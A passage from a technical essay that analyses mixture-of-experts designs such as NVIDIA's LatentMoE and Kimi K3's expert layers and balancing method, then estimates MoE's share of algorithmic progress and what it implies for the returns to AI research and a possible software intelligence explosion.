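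A token goes through the layer as follows:

1. The router scores the experts from the token's full vector and picks some of them, as in an ordinary MoE layer.
2. A matrix shortens the vector, for example from 4,096 numbers to 1,024.
3. The short vector travels to the chips that hold the chosen experts.
4. Each expert maps it to its hidden width, applies the nonlinear function and maps the result back to 1,024 numbers.
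5. The layer adds up the experts' short outputs, weighted by the router's scores.
6. A second matrix expands the sum to 4,096 numbers.
7. The layer adds the output of any shared experts, which work on the full vector throughout.

Shortening the vector by a factor of four makes each expert's matrices four times smaller, so the same memory holds four times as many experts. The designer can then use the same number of experts per token, which saves computation, or four times as many, which should improve quality. The comparison below sets both versions against a standard layer, using the shape from NVIDIA's 95-billion-parameter model. The weight and traffic figures are calculated from that shape.

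| | Standard MoE | LatentMoE, efficient version | LatentMoE, accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector length inside the experts | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Routed experts | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Used per token | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Activation ratio | 4.7% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Weights per expert | 22 million | 5.5 million | 5.5 million |
| Expert weights used per token | 132 million | 33 million | 132 million |
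| Numbers sent to experts per token | 24,576 | 6,144 | 24,576 |
| Hidden units used per token | 16,128 | 16,128 | 64,512 |

The accurate version sends each token to 24 experts instead of 6 without sending any more data. In an ordinary layer, that change would quadruple the traffic. The two extra matrices add 8.4 million weights per layer, which is small next to the 132 million expert weights that a token uses.

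### What the ablations measured

Elango and colleagues first tested how far they could shorten the vector, using models with 16 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. Quality held steady when they shortened it by up to a factor of four and got worse beyond that. When they shortened the vector without adding experts, quality dropped sharply. They attributed this to smaller models being harder to train, but a simpler explanation is that this model had lost about three-quarters of its routed expert weights.

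With four times as many experts, the efficient version matched the standard model's loss, and the accurate version reached a noticeably lower loss. The ranking was the same at 95 billion parameters. NVIDIA then trained a second set of large models that replaced most of the attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information along the text with less compute than attention.

| Model | Version | Active parameters | MMLU-Pro | MMLU | Code | Mathematics | Common sense |
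|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 billion, 300 billion tokens | Standard | 8.47 billion | 29.3 | 59.0 | 40.3 | 64.4 | 74.3 |
| | Efficient | 5.62 billion | 34.8 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 63.6 | 73.7 |
| | Accurate | 8.44 billion | 34.9 | 62.2 | 41.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 |
| 73 billion with Mamba, 1 trillion tokens | Standard | 8.09 billion | 48.3 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| | Efficient | 5.91 billion | 51.3 | 71.3 | 53.1 | 77.0 | 80.8 |
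| | Accurate | 8.02 billion | 52.9 | 72.1 | 55.1 | 80.2 | 82.1 |

The accurate version did better than the standard model on every measure at equal size and compute. Its gains were largest on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and small elsewhere in the first set of models. The efficient version did slightly worse than the standard model on mathematics and common sense in both sets.

The efficient 95-billion-parameter model had a third fewer active parameters than the standard model but matched its loss after the same number of tokens, so the standard design needed roughly 1.5 times as much compute. Both models trained on the same data, with settings tuned for the standard design.

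Not all of the 1.5 comes from shortening the vectors. The efficient version also has an activation ratio a quarter as high, and lower ratios save compute in ordinary MoE models too. The standard model was also a fairly weak baseline. Its experts were about a sixth of the width of a dense block, while Tian and colleagues found the best width to be about 1/24. By their formula, splitting each standard expert into four, with no change to the vector, would have cut compute by a factor of about 1.18. The comparison does not include such a model, which would have been the natural control. That model would have needed four times the traffic of the accurate version, however, so LatentMoE would still be an improvement where bandwidth is limited.

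The accurate version runs at roughly the same speed as an ordinary MoE model. In tests on two H100 chips, it generated 12 percent fewer tokens per second than the ordinary model when serving one user, 4 percent more with four users and 6 percent fewer with 128.

### The estimate of 350 billion extra parameters

In *Think Smart About Sparse Compute*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues at NVIDIA also estimated that a standard trillion-parameter model would need 350 billion more parameters to match a LatentMoE one, and that the larger model would be up to 3.5 times slower to serve.

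The estimate started from six dense Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The group fitted a curve relating their MMLU scores to their size, and used it to convert an improvement in score into an equivalent increase in parameters. For a version of Kimi K2 with latent experts, the improvement was equivalent to having 1.35 times as many parameters. The group then designed a hypothetical standard model of that size by giving K2 80 layers instead of 61, and compared the speeds of the two models in a simulator. The larger standard model was between 1.24 and 3.46 times slower, depending on how many users each chip served and how quickly they needed replies.

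I would not put much weight on the figure of 350 billion.

The trillion-parameter LatentMoE model exists only in the simulator, and the curve comes from dense models of at most 32 billion parameters. The curve also rests on a single benchmark, MMLU, where scores depend heavily on training data. The measured results at 73 and 95 billion parameters are much better evidence that the design works.

### Kimi K3's Stable LatentMoE

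NVIDIA adopted LatentMoE for its Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models, and Moonshot then used it at a much larger scale in Kimi K3. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3's expert layer as essentially the same as Nemotron 3 Ultra's.

*GC-MoE K3* (2026) reports that K3 shortens each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, a factor of two compared with NVIDIA's four. Each of the 896 routed experts has a hidden width of 3,072 and about 33 million weights. At full vector length, each would have about 66 million, so the same memory would hold only 448 experts. Two shared experts process every token at full length.

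K3 sends each token to 16 experts, twice as many as K2, but it sends each expert a vector half as long (3,584 numbers instead of 7,168). Both models therefore send 57,344 numbers per token in each layer.

The word "stable" in the name refers to two additions that stop numbers inside the layer from growing too large. A routed token now passes through four matrix multiplications almost in a row (shorten, expert in, expert out, expand), and each can enlarge the numbers from the previous one. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, this made the values grow uncontrollably at K3's size.

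The first addition, RMSNorm, rescales the experts' combined output just before the layer expands it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the square root of its average squared value, so an output ten times too large comes out at the normal size.

The other change is to the nonlinear function inside each expert. Like most recent models, K3 has two input matrices per expert and multiplies their results number by number. Two large results give a huge product, so K3 puts a soft cap on each factor using the function β × tanh(x/β), which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and never exceeds β. arxiviq reports in *Kimi K3* that the caps are 4 and 25, so no product can exceed 100.

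New designs also need new software. LMSYS developers adapting the serving program SGLang to K3 found that no existing routine for MoE layers worked on K3's latent experts without changes (LMSYS, 2026).

### Quantile Balancing

DeepSeek's bias method depends on a well-chosen step size, which is hard to find with hundreds of experts. K3's method, Quantile Balancing, calculates directly how large each expert's bias should be:

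1. For each token, the program finds the cutoff, the score that an expert must beat to be among the 16 that the token uses.
2. It subtracts the cutoff from each expert's own score. The result is the expert's margin for that token, and a positive margin means that the token uses the expert.
3. For each expert, it ranks the margins of all the tokens in the batch and finds the value that exactly the right share of tokens exceeds. For K3 that share is 16/896, or 1 in 56.
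4. It sets the expert's bias to the negative of that value.

For example, suppose an expert should receive two of eight tokens, and its margins for them are 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.05, −0.04, −0.10, −0.20 and −0.35. Four margins are above zero, so four tokens use the expert. A bias of −0.18 leaves only the first two above zero. The older method, with a fixed step of 0.001, would take 180 batches to reach this bias. An expert with too few tokens gets a positive bias in the same way.

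One calculation doesn't balance the load perfectly, because changing all the biases at once also moves the cutoffs. According to Neurohive, the loads settle within a few steps.

Ranking millions of margins across many machines would take too long, so each machine sorts its margins into 1,000 bins per expert, and the machines add up their counts once per step. The combined counts locate the right value to within the width of one bin. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) presents a way to find the exact value and reports better results than averaging the values each machine finds on its own, in experiments with one model size and one random seed. The same paper cites an April 2026 test of Quantile Balancing on a model with 32 billion parameters and 10²² FLOPs of training compute, so the method had outside support before K3 appeared.

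Even with good biases, one batch can overload some chips. Moonshot's training software, MoonEP, temporarily copies busy experts onto other chips so that every chip processes exactly the same number of tokens. Moonshot proved that this is always possible if each chip has room for as many copies as it has experts of its own. With 896 experts on 64 chips, for example, each chip would hold 14 experts and at most 14 copies.

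Because the loads are equal, the size of every array is known in advance, and the processor that issues instructions no longer has to read them from the chips at each layer. Unlike GShard, MoonEP gets fixed sizes without dropping any tokens, but it uses extra memory and has to move the copied weights.

### The 2.5-fold gain over Kimi K2

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts K3's improvement in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2 at about 2.5. Neurohive explains this as a compute multiplier: K3 reaches the same loss on held-out text with about 2.5 times fewer FLOPs. Both models use MoE, but the figure covers far more than the experts. Between K2 and K3, Moonshot also changed:

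- the attention layers, about three-quarters of which now use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of a growing cache;
- the connections between layers, which now let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones;
- the training data;
- the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size, the shape of the model and the number of tokens per parameter.

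Neither the report's abstract nor the announcement gives a separate figure for the experts. Some of the other changes clearly helped. Raschka notes that the new connections between layers lowered the loss slightly but consistently, while adding about 4 percent to the training cost. In Moonshot's tests, a cosine learning-rate schedule also gave a lower final loss than holding the rate steady and reducing it at the end, even with settings tuned separately for each schedule.

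A generous estimate of the experts' contribution is a factor of about 1.6, which combines NVIDIA's factor of 1.5 with the 5 percent from K3's lower activation ratio. That leaves another factor of 1.6 for everything else. The experts probably contributed less, because NVIDIA's factor already includes a benefit from sparsity, it came from stronger compression than K3 uses, and K2's experts were already much finer than those in NVIDIA's standard model.

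Moonshot published the weights of its next release, K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. Raschka describes a new attention mechanism in 24 of the model's 93 layers, which lets each token attend to at most 2,048 earlier positions at a time.

### Lookup memories

A model can also gain weights without much more computation by looking up stored vectors in a very large table. Finding the right entry is difficult. A router like K3's compares each token with every expert, which is fast enough for 896 experts but would be far too slow for a million.

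In 2024 Xu Owen He of Google DeepMind described a way to choose among more than a million experts in *Mixture of A Million Experts*. Each expert has a single hidden unit. The layer splits a token's query vector into two halves and compares each half with its own set of 1,024 stored keys. Every pair of keys, one from each set, identifies one expert, so about 2,000 comparisons are enough to search 1,048,576 experts. At equal training compute, He's small test models reached a lower perplexity than dense models and MoE models with large experts. However, the layer has to fetch many small pieces of data from scattered places in memory, which current chips do slowly.

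DeepSeek's Engram, which the company described in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, uses a fixed formula instead of a router. The formula converts the last two or three tokens of the text into a position in a table, and Engram retrieves the vector stored there. The model then scales that vector according to the context. This suits names and set phrases, which a model would otherwise need several layers to recognise.

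Engram also avoids much of the communication problem. An MoE layer selects a token's experts only when the token reaches it, but the positions of the vectors in Engram's table depend only on the text. The computer can therefore fetch the vectors in advance and keep the table in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on the chips.

DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-parameter model that had an Engram table with an MoE model of the same total size and the same computation per token. The Engram model scored about 3 points higher on MMLU, 5 points higher on BBH and 3 points higher on HumanEval. The gain in reasoning is surprising because the table is essentially a store of phrases. DeepSeek attributes it to the table handling routine recall that the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more of the network for harder work. The model performed best when the table received about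 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that would otherwise have gone to inactive experts, and larger tables made it worse.

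## How much of overall algorithmic progress comes from mixture-of-experts

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given quality fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Mixture-of-experts contributed only a small part of that. Its share is much larger when measured from the first transformers instead of the LSTMs of 2012, and larger still if the MoE designs of 2024 and 2025 are included.

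### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of past language models. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives their estimate as a threefold gain in compute efficiency per year, with a wide 95 percent interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. He adds that the model assumed all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false and could have biased the result badly. The researchers ran no experiments, so the estimate can't be used to tell which inventions mattered.

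Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total efficiency gain from individual inventions, but their experiments with small models explained very little of it. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Figures from other papers for MoE (2×), better data (3×) and better tokenization (1.6×) raised the combined factor to only 76.

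They got much closer by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for 2023 training budgets, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The latest version of their paper arrives at a factor of 3,360, without counting data or tokens:

| Change | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better split of compute between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
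| Mixture-of-experts | 2 | 9% |
| Other refinements | about 1.3 | 3% |

Because the factors multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain. The last two rows come from a combined factor of 2.6, and dividing that by MoE's factor of 2 leaves about 1.3.

The total is very uncertain, and errors in the LSTM curve affect it much more than errors in the MoE factor. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the largest factor in the table is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25 percent gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860.

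### Where the factor of 2 comes from

Gundlach and colleagues did not test MoE, because routing and load balancing are hard to get right in small models. If they had, they might well have found no gain. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that MoE models with slightly fewer active parameters did worse than dense ones.

They took the figure from five earlier papers instead, and treated it as an upper limit:

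- Riquelme and colleagues (2021) found a saving of slightly less than 2, in models that classify images.
- Tay and colleagues (2023) found that MoE and dense models scale similarly, but their results were noisy.
- He's 2024 experiments with a million tiny experts suggested much less than 2 at equal compute.
- OLMoE reported a larger gain, which Gundlach and colleagues discounted because it did not come from a controlled comparison across models with equal compute.
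- Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) came close to the performance of a dense model trained with about twice the compute.

Only the first two of the five papers predate DeepSeekMoE's small experts, so the age of the sources can't fully explain the low figure. The choice of comparison explains some of it. Li, Xuyang and colleagues held total parameters equal, which removes much of the benefit of adding experts. Abnar and colleagues ran a scaling study that searched for the best MoE and dense models at each budget, but none of the five papers is a study of that kind.

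The design matters more. The formula that Tian and colleagues fitted to their training runs gives a rough idea of how much three designs would save at 10²² FLOPs:

| Design | Activation ratio | Expert width, relative to a dense block | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM's ratio with full-sized experts (2021) | 3.1% | 1 | 2.6 |
| Mixtral (2023) | 25% | 7/8 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.1% | 1/14 | 7.1 |

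The first two rows apply the formula beyond its tested range, since the largest experts in the study's test of expert size were a quarter of the dense width. But they roughly agree with the factor of about 2 that Artetxe and colleagues measured for their largest models in 2021. A factor of 2 was therefore reasonable for the models that existed by 2023, where the account by Gundlach and colleagues ends, but it is far too low for current models. Gundlach and colleagues note that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may bring gains that depend on compute, and leave these to later work.

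### From 2 to 20

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, started from the same factor of 2 and raised it to perhaps 3 after a commenter pointed to refinements in DeepSeek-V3. This is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. He estimates that all improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding a well-tuned transformer itself, probably amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. To get this, he multiplies roughly 3 for MoE, 1.5 for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they left out. With 7 for MoE instead of 3, the total would be 21, or about 46 percent a year.

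The commenter argued that the field had produced more than 40 innovations while Gundlach and colleagues had tested six, and listed untested techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models. A co-author replied that these techniques came after the period the paper covers, which ends in mid-2023. That is a fair answer about that period, but it also means the paper's figure for MoE is not a sound basis for judging what has happened since.

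The number of techniques is a poor measure of the total gain, because several of those on the list are parts of a single MoE layer: smaller experts, more experts, no token dropping, a different scoring function in the router, and balancing by an adjustable bias. Under Moonshot's own scaling law, going from 256 experts to 384 gives a gain of only a factor of 1.15. In small models, the bias method lowered the loss about a tenth as much as DeepSeekMoE's improvement over GShard did, which would make it worth about 3 percent of compute. Smaller experts were worth far more than either change.

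The main published figures differ for reasons that are mostly identifiable:

| Source | Multiplier | Training compute (FLOPs) | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xuyang and colleagues | 1 to 1.8 | about 10²¹ | Equal total parameters |
| Gundlach and colleagues | up to 2 | none of their own | Literature estimate for designs up to 2023 |
| Byrnes | 2 to 3 | none | The same estimate, adjusted by guesswork |
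| OLMoE | 3 | about 10²¹ | Dense model of equal active size |
| Abnar and colleagues, 2% ratio | 7 | 10²⁰ | Very sparse, best sizes for both designs |
| Tian and colleagues, 3.4% ratio | 7 | 5 × 10²¹ | Small experts, larger budget |
| Krajewski and colleagues | about 20 | 10²⁰ | Probably a poorly tuned dense model |

A model's design affects its efficiency multiplier more than the amount of training compute does. In Tian and colleagues' formula, increasing compute from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs raises the multiplier of a design like DeepSeek-V3's by a factor of 1.6, while replacing full-sized experts with small ones raises it by a factor of 2.7.

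### A share between 9 and 56 percent

Raising the MoE factor from 2 to 7 in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues increases their total from 3,360 to about 11,800, closer to the 22,000 estimated by Ho and colleagues. This shows how much MoE contributes to the total when the account runs up to the present. It doesn't help explain Ho and colleagues' older estimate, because the designs that save a factor of 7 in compute came after 2023.

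The starting point has an even larger effect. The switch from LSTMs to transformers dwarfs everything that came later, and anyone interested in recent architecture research should leave it out. MoE's share of the gain is then:

| Starting point | With a factor of 2 for MoE | With a factor of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 9% | 21% |
| Early transformers | 31% | 56% |

In the second row of the table, MoE is the largest improvement to the transformer if its factor is 7. The better split between model size and training text comes next, at 3.7, and the other refinements together reduce compute by a factor of only about 1.3. These shares assume that the gains multiply, which they often don't. Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7 when they multiplied the separate gains of everything they tested, but the full set of changes reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. The table also leaves out newer optimizers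 such as Muon, which Moonshot used for Kimi K2. The commenter on Byrnes's post puts Muon's gain at about a factor of 2.

### Better text or better models

The shares also exclude the effect of training data, because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different texts. A set of small training runs from September 2026 measured this effect with benchmarks instead. The experimenters took an open model recipe and a public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and corpus, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

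At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and switching from the oldest data to the newest cut it by a factor of 12. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a dense model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest corpus consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the newest, UltraFineWeb, was filtered from a much larger collection by a trained classifier. Both changes together cut compute by a factor of about 15, much less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two factors, so here too the gains overlap.

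All the recipes used dense models, so the factor of 3.7 includes no gain from MoE. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a compute saving of a factor of 3.6 for a sparse design with small experts at the same 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is within the range they fitted. If that saving carried over to benchmark scores and multiplied with the 3.7, model improvements would reduce compute by a factor of about 13, roughly the same as data improvements. The claim that pretraining progress has come mostly from data therefore depends partly on leaving out MoE, the largest recent change to the architecture.

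The balance might also shift from data filtering toward MoE at larger compute budgets. The experimenters suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since large ones have spare capacity and need more text than a heavily filtered corpus can supply. Forethought cites a paper reporting that filtering eventually does harm as compute grows, while the saving from MoE rises with compute in most of the direct comparisons.

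The experimenters argue that model research mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, and they count MoE among the examples. This fits much of the engineering since GShard, such as balancing loads and overlapping communication between chips with computation. But the architecture also helps at smaller scales. Controlled comparisons have found that MoE models reach the same loss as dense models with several times less compute even at 10²⁰ FLOPs, a budget that dense models can use without difficulty.

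### When a saving grows without new research

Under Tian and colleagues' formula, an MoE model with an activation ratio of 3.1 percent and optimally sized experts saves a factor of 7.2 in compute at 10²² FLOPs, and the same design saves a factor of about 14.5 at 10²⁵. The second figure is highly speculative because 10²⁵ FLOPs is far beyond any run used to fit or test the formula.

The table shows how much compute a dense model would need to match each combination of design and budget:

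| | Budget of 10²² FLOPs | Budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| MoE model | 7.2 × 10²² | 1.45 × 10²⁶ |

If a laboratory adopts MoE and then buys a thousand times as much compute, it gains a factor of 7.2 from the design and about 2,000 from the extra compute. If it buys the compute first, it gains a factor of 1,000 from the compute and 14.5 from the design. The total gain is the same in either order. The extra factor of 2 arises only from combining the two changes, so arithmetic alone can't assign it to one of them.

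How to count MoE's contribution depends on the question. Testing whether architecture research is running out of gains requires a comparison at fixed compute, which leaves out the extra factor of 2. For a laboratory deciding whether to adopt MoE at 10²⁵ FLOPs, the relevant figure is 14.5. An estimate of how fast AI would improve without more chips should use the multiplier at today's compute budgets and exclude any growth from larger ones.

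The extra factor would be easy to mistake for steady research progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the formula's saving would rise by about 15 percent a year even if the design never changed. That is half of Byrnes's estimate for all improvements to the core learning method.

Forethought gives a larger example of the same effect, based on an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. In that version, the total gain by 2025 was 21,400-fold with growing training budgets, but would have been only 155-fold if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Most of the difference comes from the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM.

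Still, a design rarely keeps working unchanged when compute grows a thousandfold. Kimi K3's latent experts needed extra normalisation and caps on their activations to train stably, and its hundreds of experts needed a new balancing method. Some research therefore goes into preserving a known saving at larger scale, and a comparison at fixed compute does not measure the contribution of that work.

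Byrnes suspects a related form of double counting in Amodei's estimate that algorithmic progress is now perhaps fourfold a year. Suppose a laboratory uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and falls to 40 percent because the larger cluster spends more time on communication. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, the 1.5-fold speed-up is real, but anyone who has already counted all the new chips as extra compute can't also count it as algorithmic progress. The risk of double counting is high for MoE models because they lose so much time to communication.

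### The returns to research effort

These distinctions matter for forecasts of what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Economists summarise the relation between research and progress in one number, the returns to research effort, r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives it from a standard model of innovation:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

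A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become as efficiency rises. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The returns are r = λ/β.

If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side must stay constant, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. That gives the version used by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*:

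r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency when r is 1, quadruples it when r is 2, and raises it by about 41 percent when r is 0.5.

If AI systems do all the research, r = 1 is the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress. Doubling the systems' efficiency doubles the amount of research that the same chips can do. If r is above 1, this more than doubles efficiency again, so progress accelerates without new hardware, which Forethought and others call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

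Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Epoch AI has its best data for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test and record each improvement, and finds an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Its median estimates exceed 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but each of these rests on a single average growth rate. For the US economy, it estimates an r of about 0.25 to 0.32.

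*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives two estimates for language models of r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. The first measures effort by the number of published papers and puts r above 1. The second uses OpenAI's staff, which grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, and its computing budget, which grew at 1.3. With compute weighted at two-thirds, effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew at 1.1, so r is about 0.96.

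But researchers also need compute to run experiments, and automating their work doesn't provide more of it. In a simple model where compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by the remaining third, which brings it down to about 0.3. By this estimate, the feedback loop would die out.

Cunningham and colleagues also treat r as only one part of the feedback loop, since higher efficiency must make AI systems more capable and more capable systems must speed up research. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9 percent and rising.

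MoE fits this framework imperfectly. Epoch AI notes that the threshold is exact only for efficiency in running AI systems, because that determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. MoE's best-documented savings, however, are in training. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculate that some MoE models are slower to serve than dense models of equal quality, so a sevenfold saving in training may not produce seven times as many AI researchers.

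### If the gains are steady

In the earlier table, the multiplier at equal compute rose from 2.6 for the GLaM-like design in 2021 to 7.1 for the DeepSeek-V3 design in 2024, or about 1.45 doublings. A rough estimate of r for this line of research is therefore 1.45 divided by the number of times cumulative effort doubled over the same period.

r was exactly 1 if the effort grew 2.7-fold and about 0.5 if it grew eightfold. Either increase would be large for three years, but the field also grew a lot in that time, so either seems possible.

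If each doubling of research effort kept reducing the compute needed by the same proportion, MoE research would be evidence against the view that architectural improvements are running out. It would still not imply an intelligence explosion, because each doubling of effort could steadily yield well under one doubling of efficiency. Progress could also be steady over time despite poor returns if laboratories had to keep multiplying their effort to maintain it.

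### If most of the gain came early

An average over past years would then overstate the returns to future work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicate web pages from the text, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Smaller experts may be a third, since the experts in DeepSeek-V3 are already close to the best size according to Tian and colleagues' formula.

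Increasing sparsity illustrates the decline. By the same formula, halving the activation ratio saves a factor of 1.46 in a moderately sparse model but only 1.12 in a very sparse one. If each halving took the same proportional increase in research effort, r for this kind of improvement would be 70 percent lower for the very sparse model. The real decline could be steeper, since very sparse models are also harder to balance and to run on many chips.

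Cunningham and colleagues describe how overall progress comes to depend on components with more room for improvement when one component has a ceiling. If software uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, better software can at most double the speed achieved, however many researchers work on the problem. A low r for MoE would therefore be one more example of an idea that brought quick gains and then smaller ones. It would not prove a low r for AI research in general, because researchers could move on to attention, lookup memories or training data.

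Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI systems to help less with architecture than with tasks such as speeding up inference, where checking an idea takes little compute. Testing a new expert design properly takes many training runs at several scales.

### If the gains depend on compute

Existing estimates of r may attribute progress to research that came from larger compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates from Gundlach and colleagues of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Combined with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the growth in OpenAI's research effort, these rates give an r of 0.35 for small models and 0.80 at the frontier. The same research appears more than twice as productive at the frontier, where compute has also grown.

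In a software intelligence explosion, compute stays fixed by definition. MoE models would keep the saving they already have, but the saving, which grows with larger training runs, would stop growing. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho considers such an explosion less likely for this reason. He also thinks overall software progress is faster than the threefold a year used in most estimates of r, which would make an explosion more likely.

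Forethought argues that dependence on compute could also make an explosion more likely. If some algorithms work only above a certain scale, each increase in compute makes a new set of them usable, and researchers can infer little about the size of that set from the earlier ones. AI researchers starting with much larger training runs than today's might find many improvements that earlier researchers could not have noticed.

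MoE gives this argument some support. A researcher limited to the smallest models of Li, Rothermel and colleagues could easily conclude that experts make models worse. But experts start to help at sizes far below those of current frontier models, so this is weak evidence about what might appear at 10²⁷ FLOPs or above.

Forethought also concludes that if most algorithmic gains depend on compute, limiting the size of training runs would slow AI progress more effectively than people have assumed, and banning algorithmic research would be less necessary. Trying to slow research while budgets keep growing would work badly, because larger runs make good ideas easier to spot. MoE offers only mild support for this argument, because its saving doubles over a thousandfold increase in compute, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows much faster.

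### The missing count of research effort

The value of r for MoE cannot be calculated because its denominator is unknown. Nobody has published a count of the people, experiments or computing time that went into MoE research in any year since 2017.

Paper counts and company headcounts are both poor substitutes. Paper counts omit most of the work inside companies, and a count limited to MoE papers would also leave out ideas borrowed from elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let a layer add its output to its input. Transformers depend on these connections, which were heavily inspired by work on computer vision. Company headcounts include people who don't work on architecture and exclude academics whose results the company uses.

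Experiments would be a better measure, since they use most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Experimentation seems to have grown quickly, judging by the published MoE scaling studies. Clark and colleagues trained 168 models for their 2022 study, Tian and colleagues over 300 in 2025, and Li, Rothermel and colleagues over 2,000 in 2026. But these runs varied greatly in size, and the laboratories with the largest budgets rarely publish their experiments.

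The numerator is also incomplete, because no group has trained the main MoE designs from 2021 to 2026 on the same data, with equally careful tuning, at several large budgets. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain for Kimi K3 over K2 doesn't isolate the effect of MoE, since the data, attention and optimizer changed along with the experts. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and data. Those figures would cover all AI research, so estimating r for MoE would also require companies to record how much of that spending went into experts and routers.
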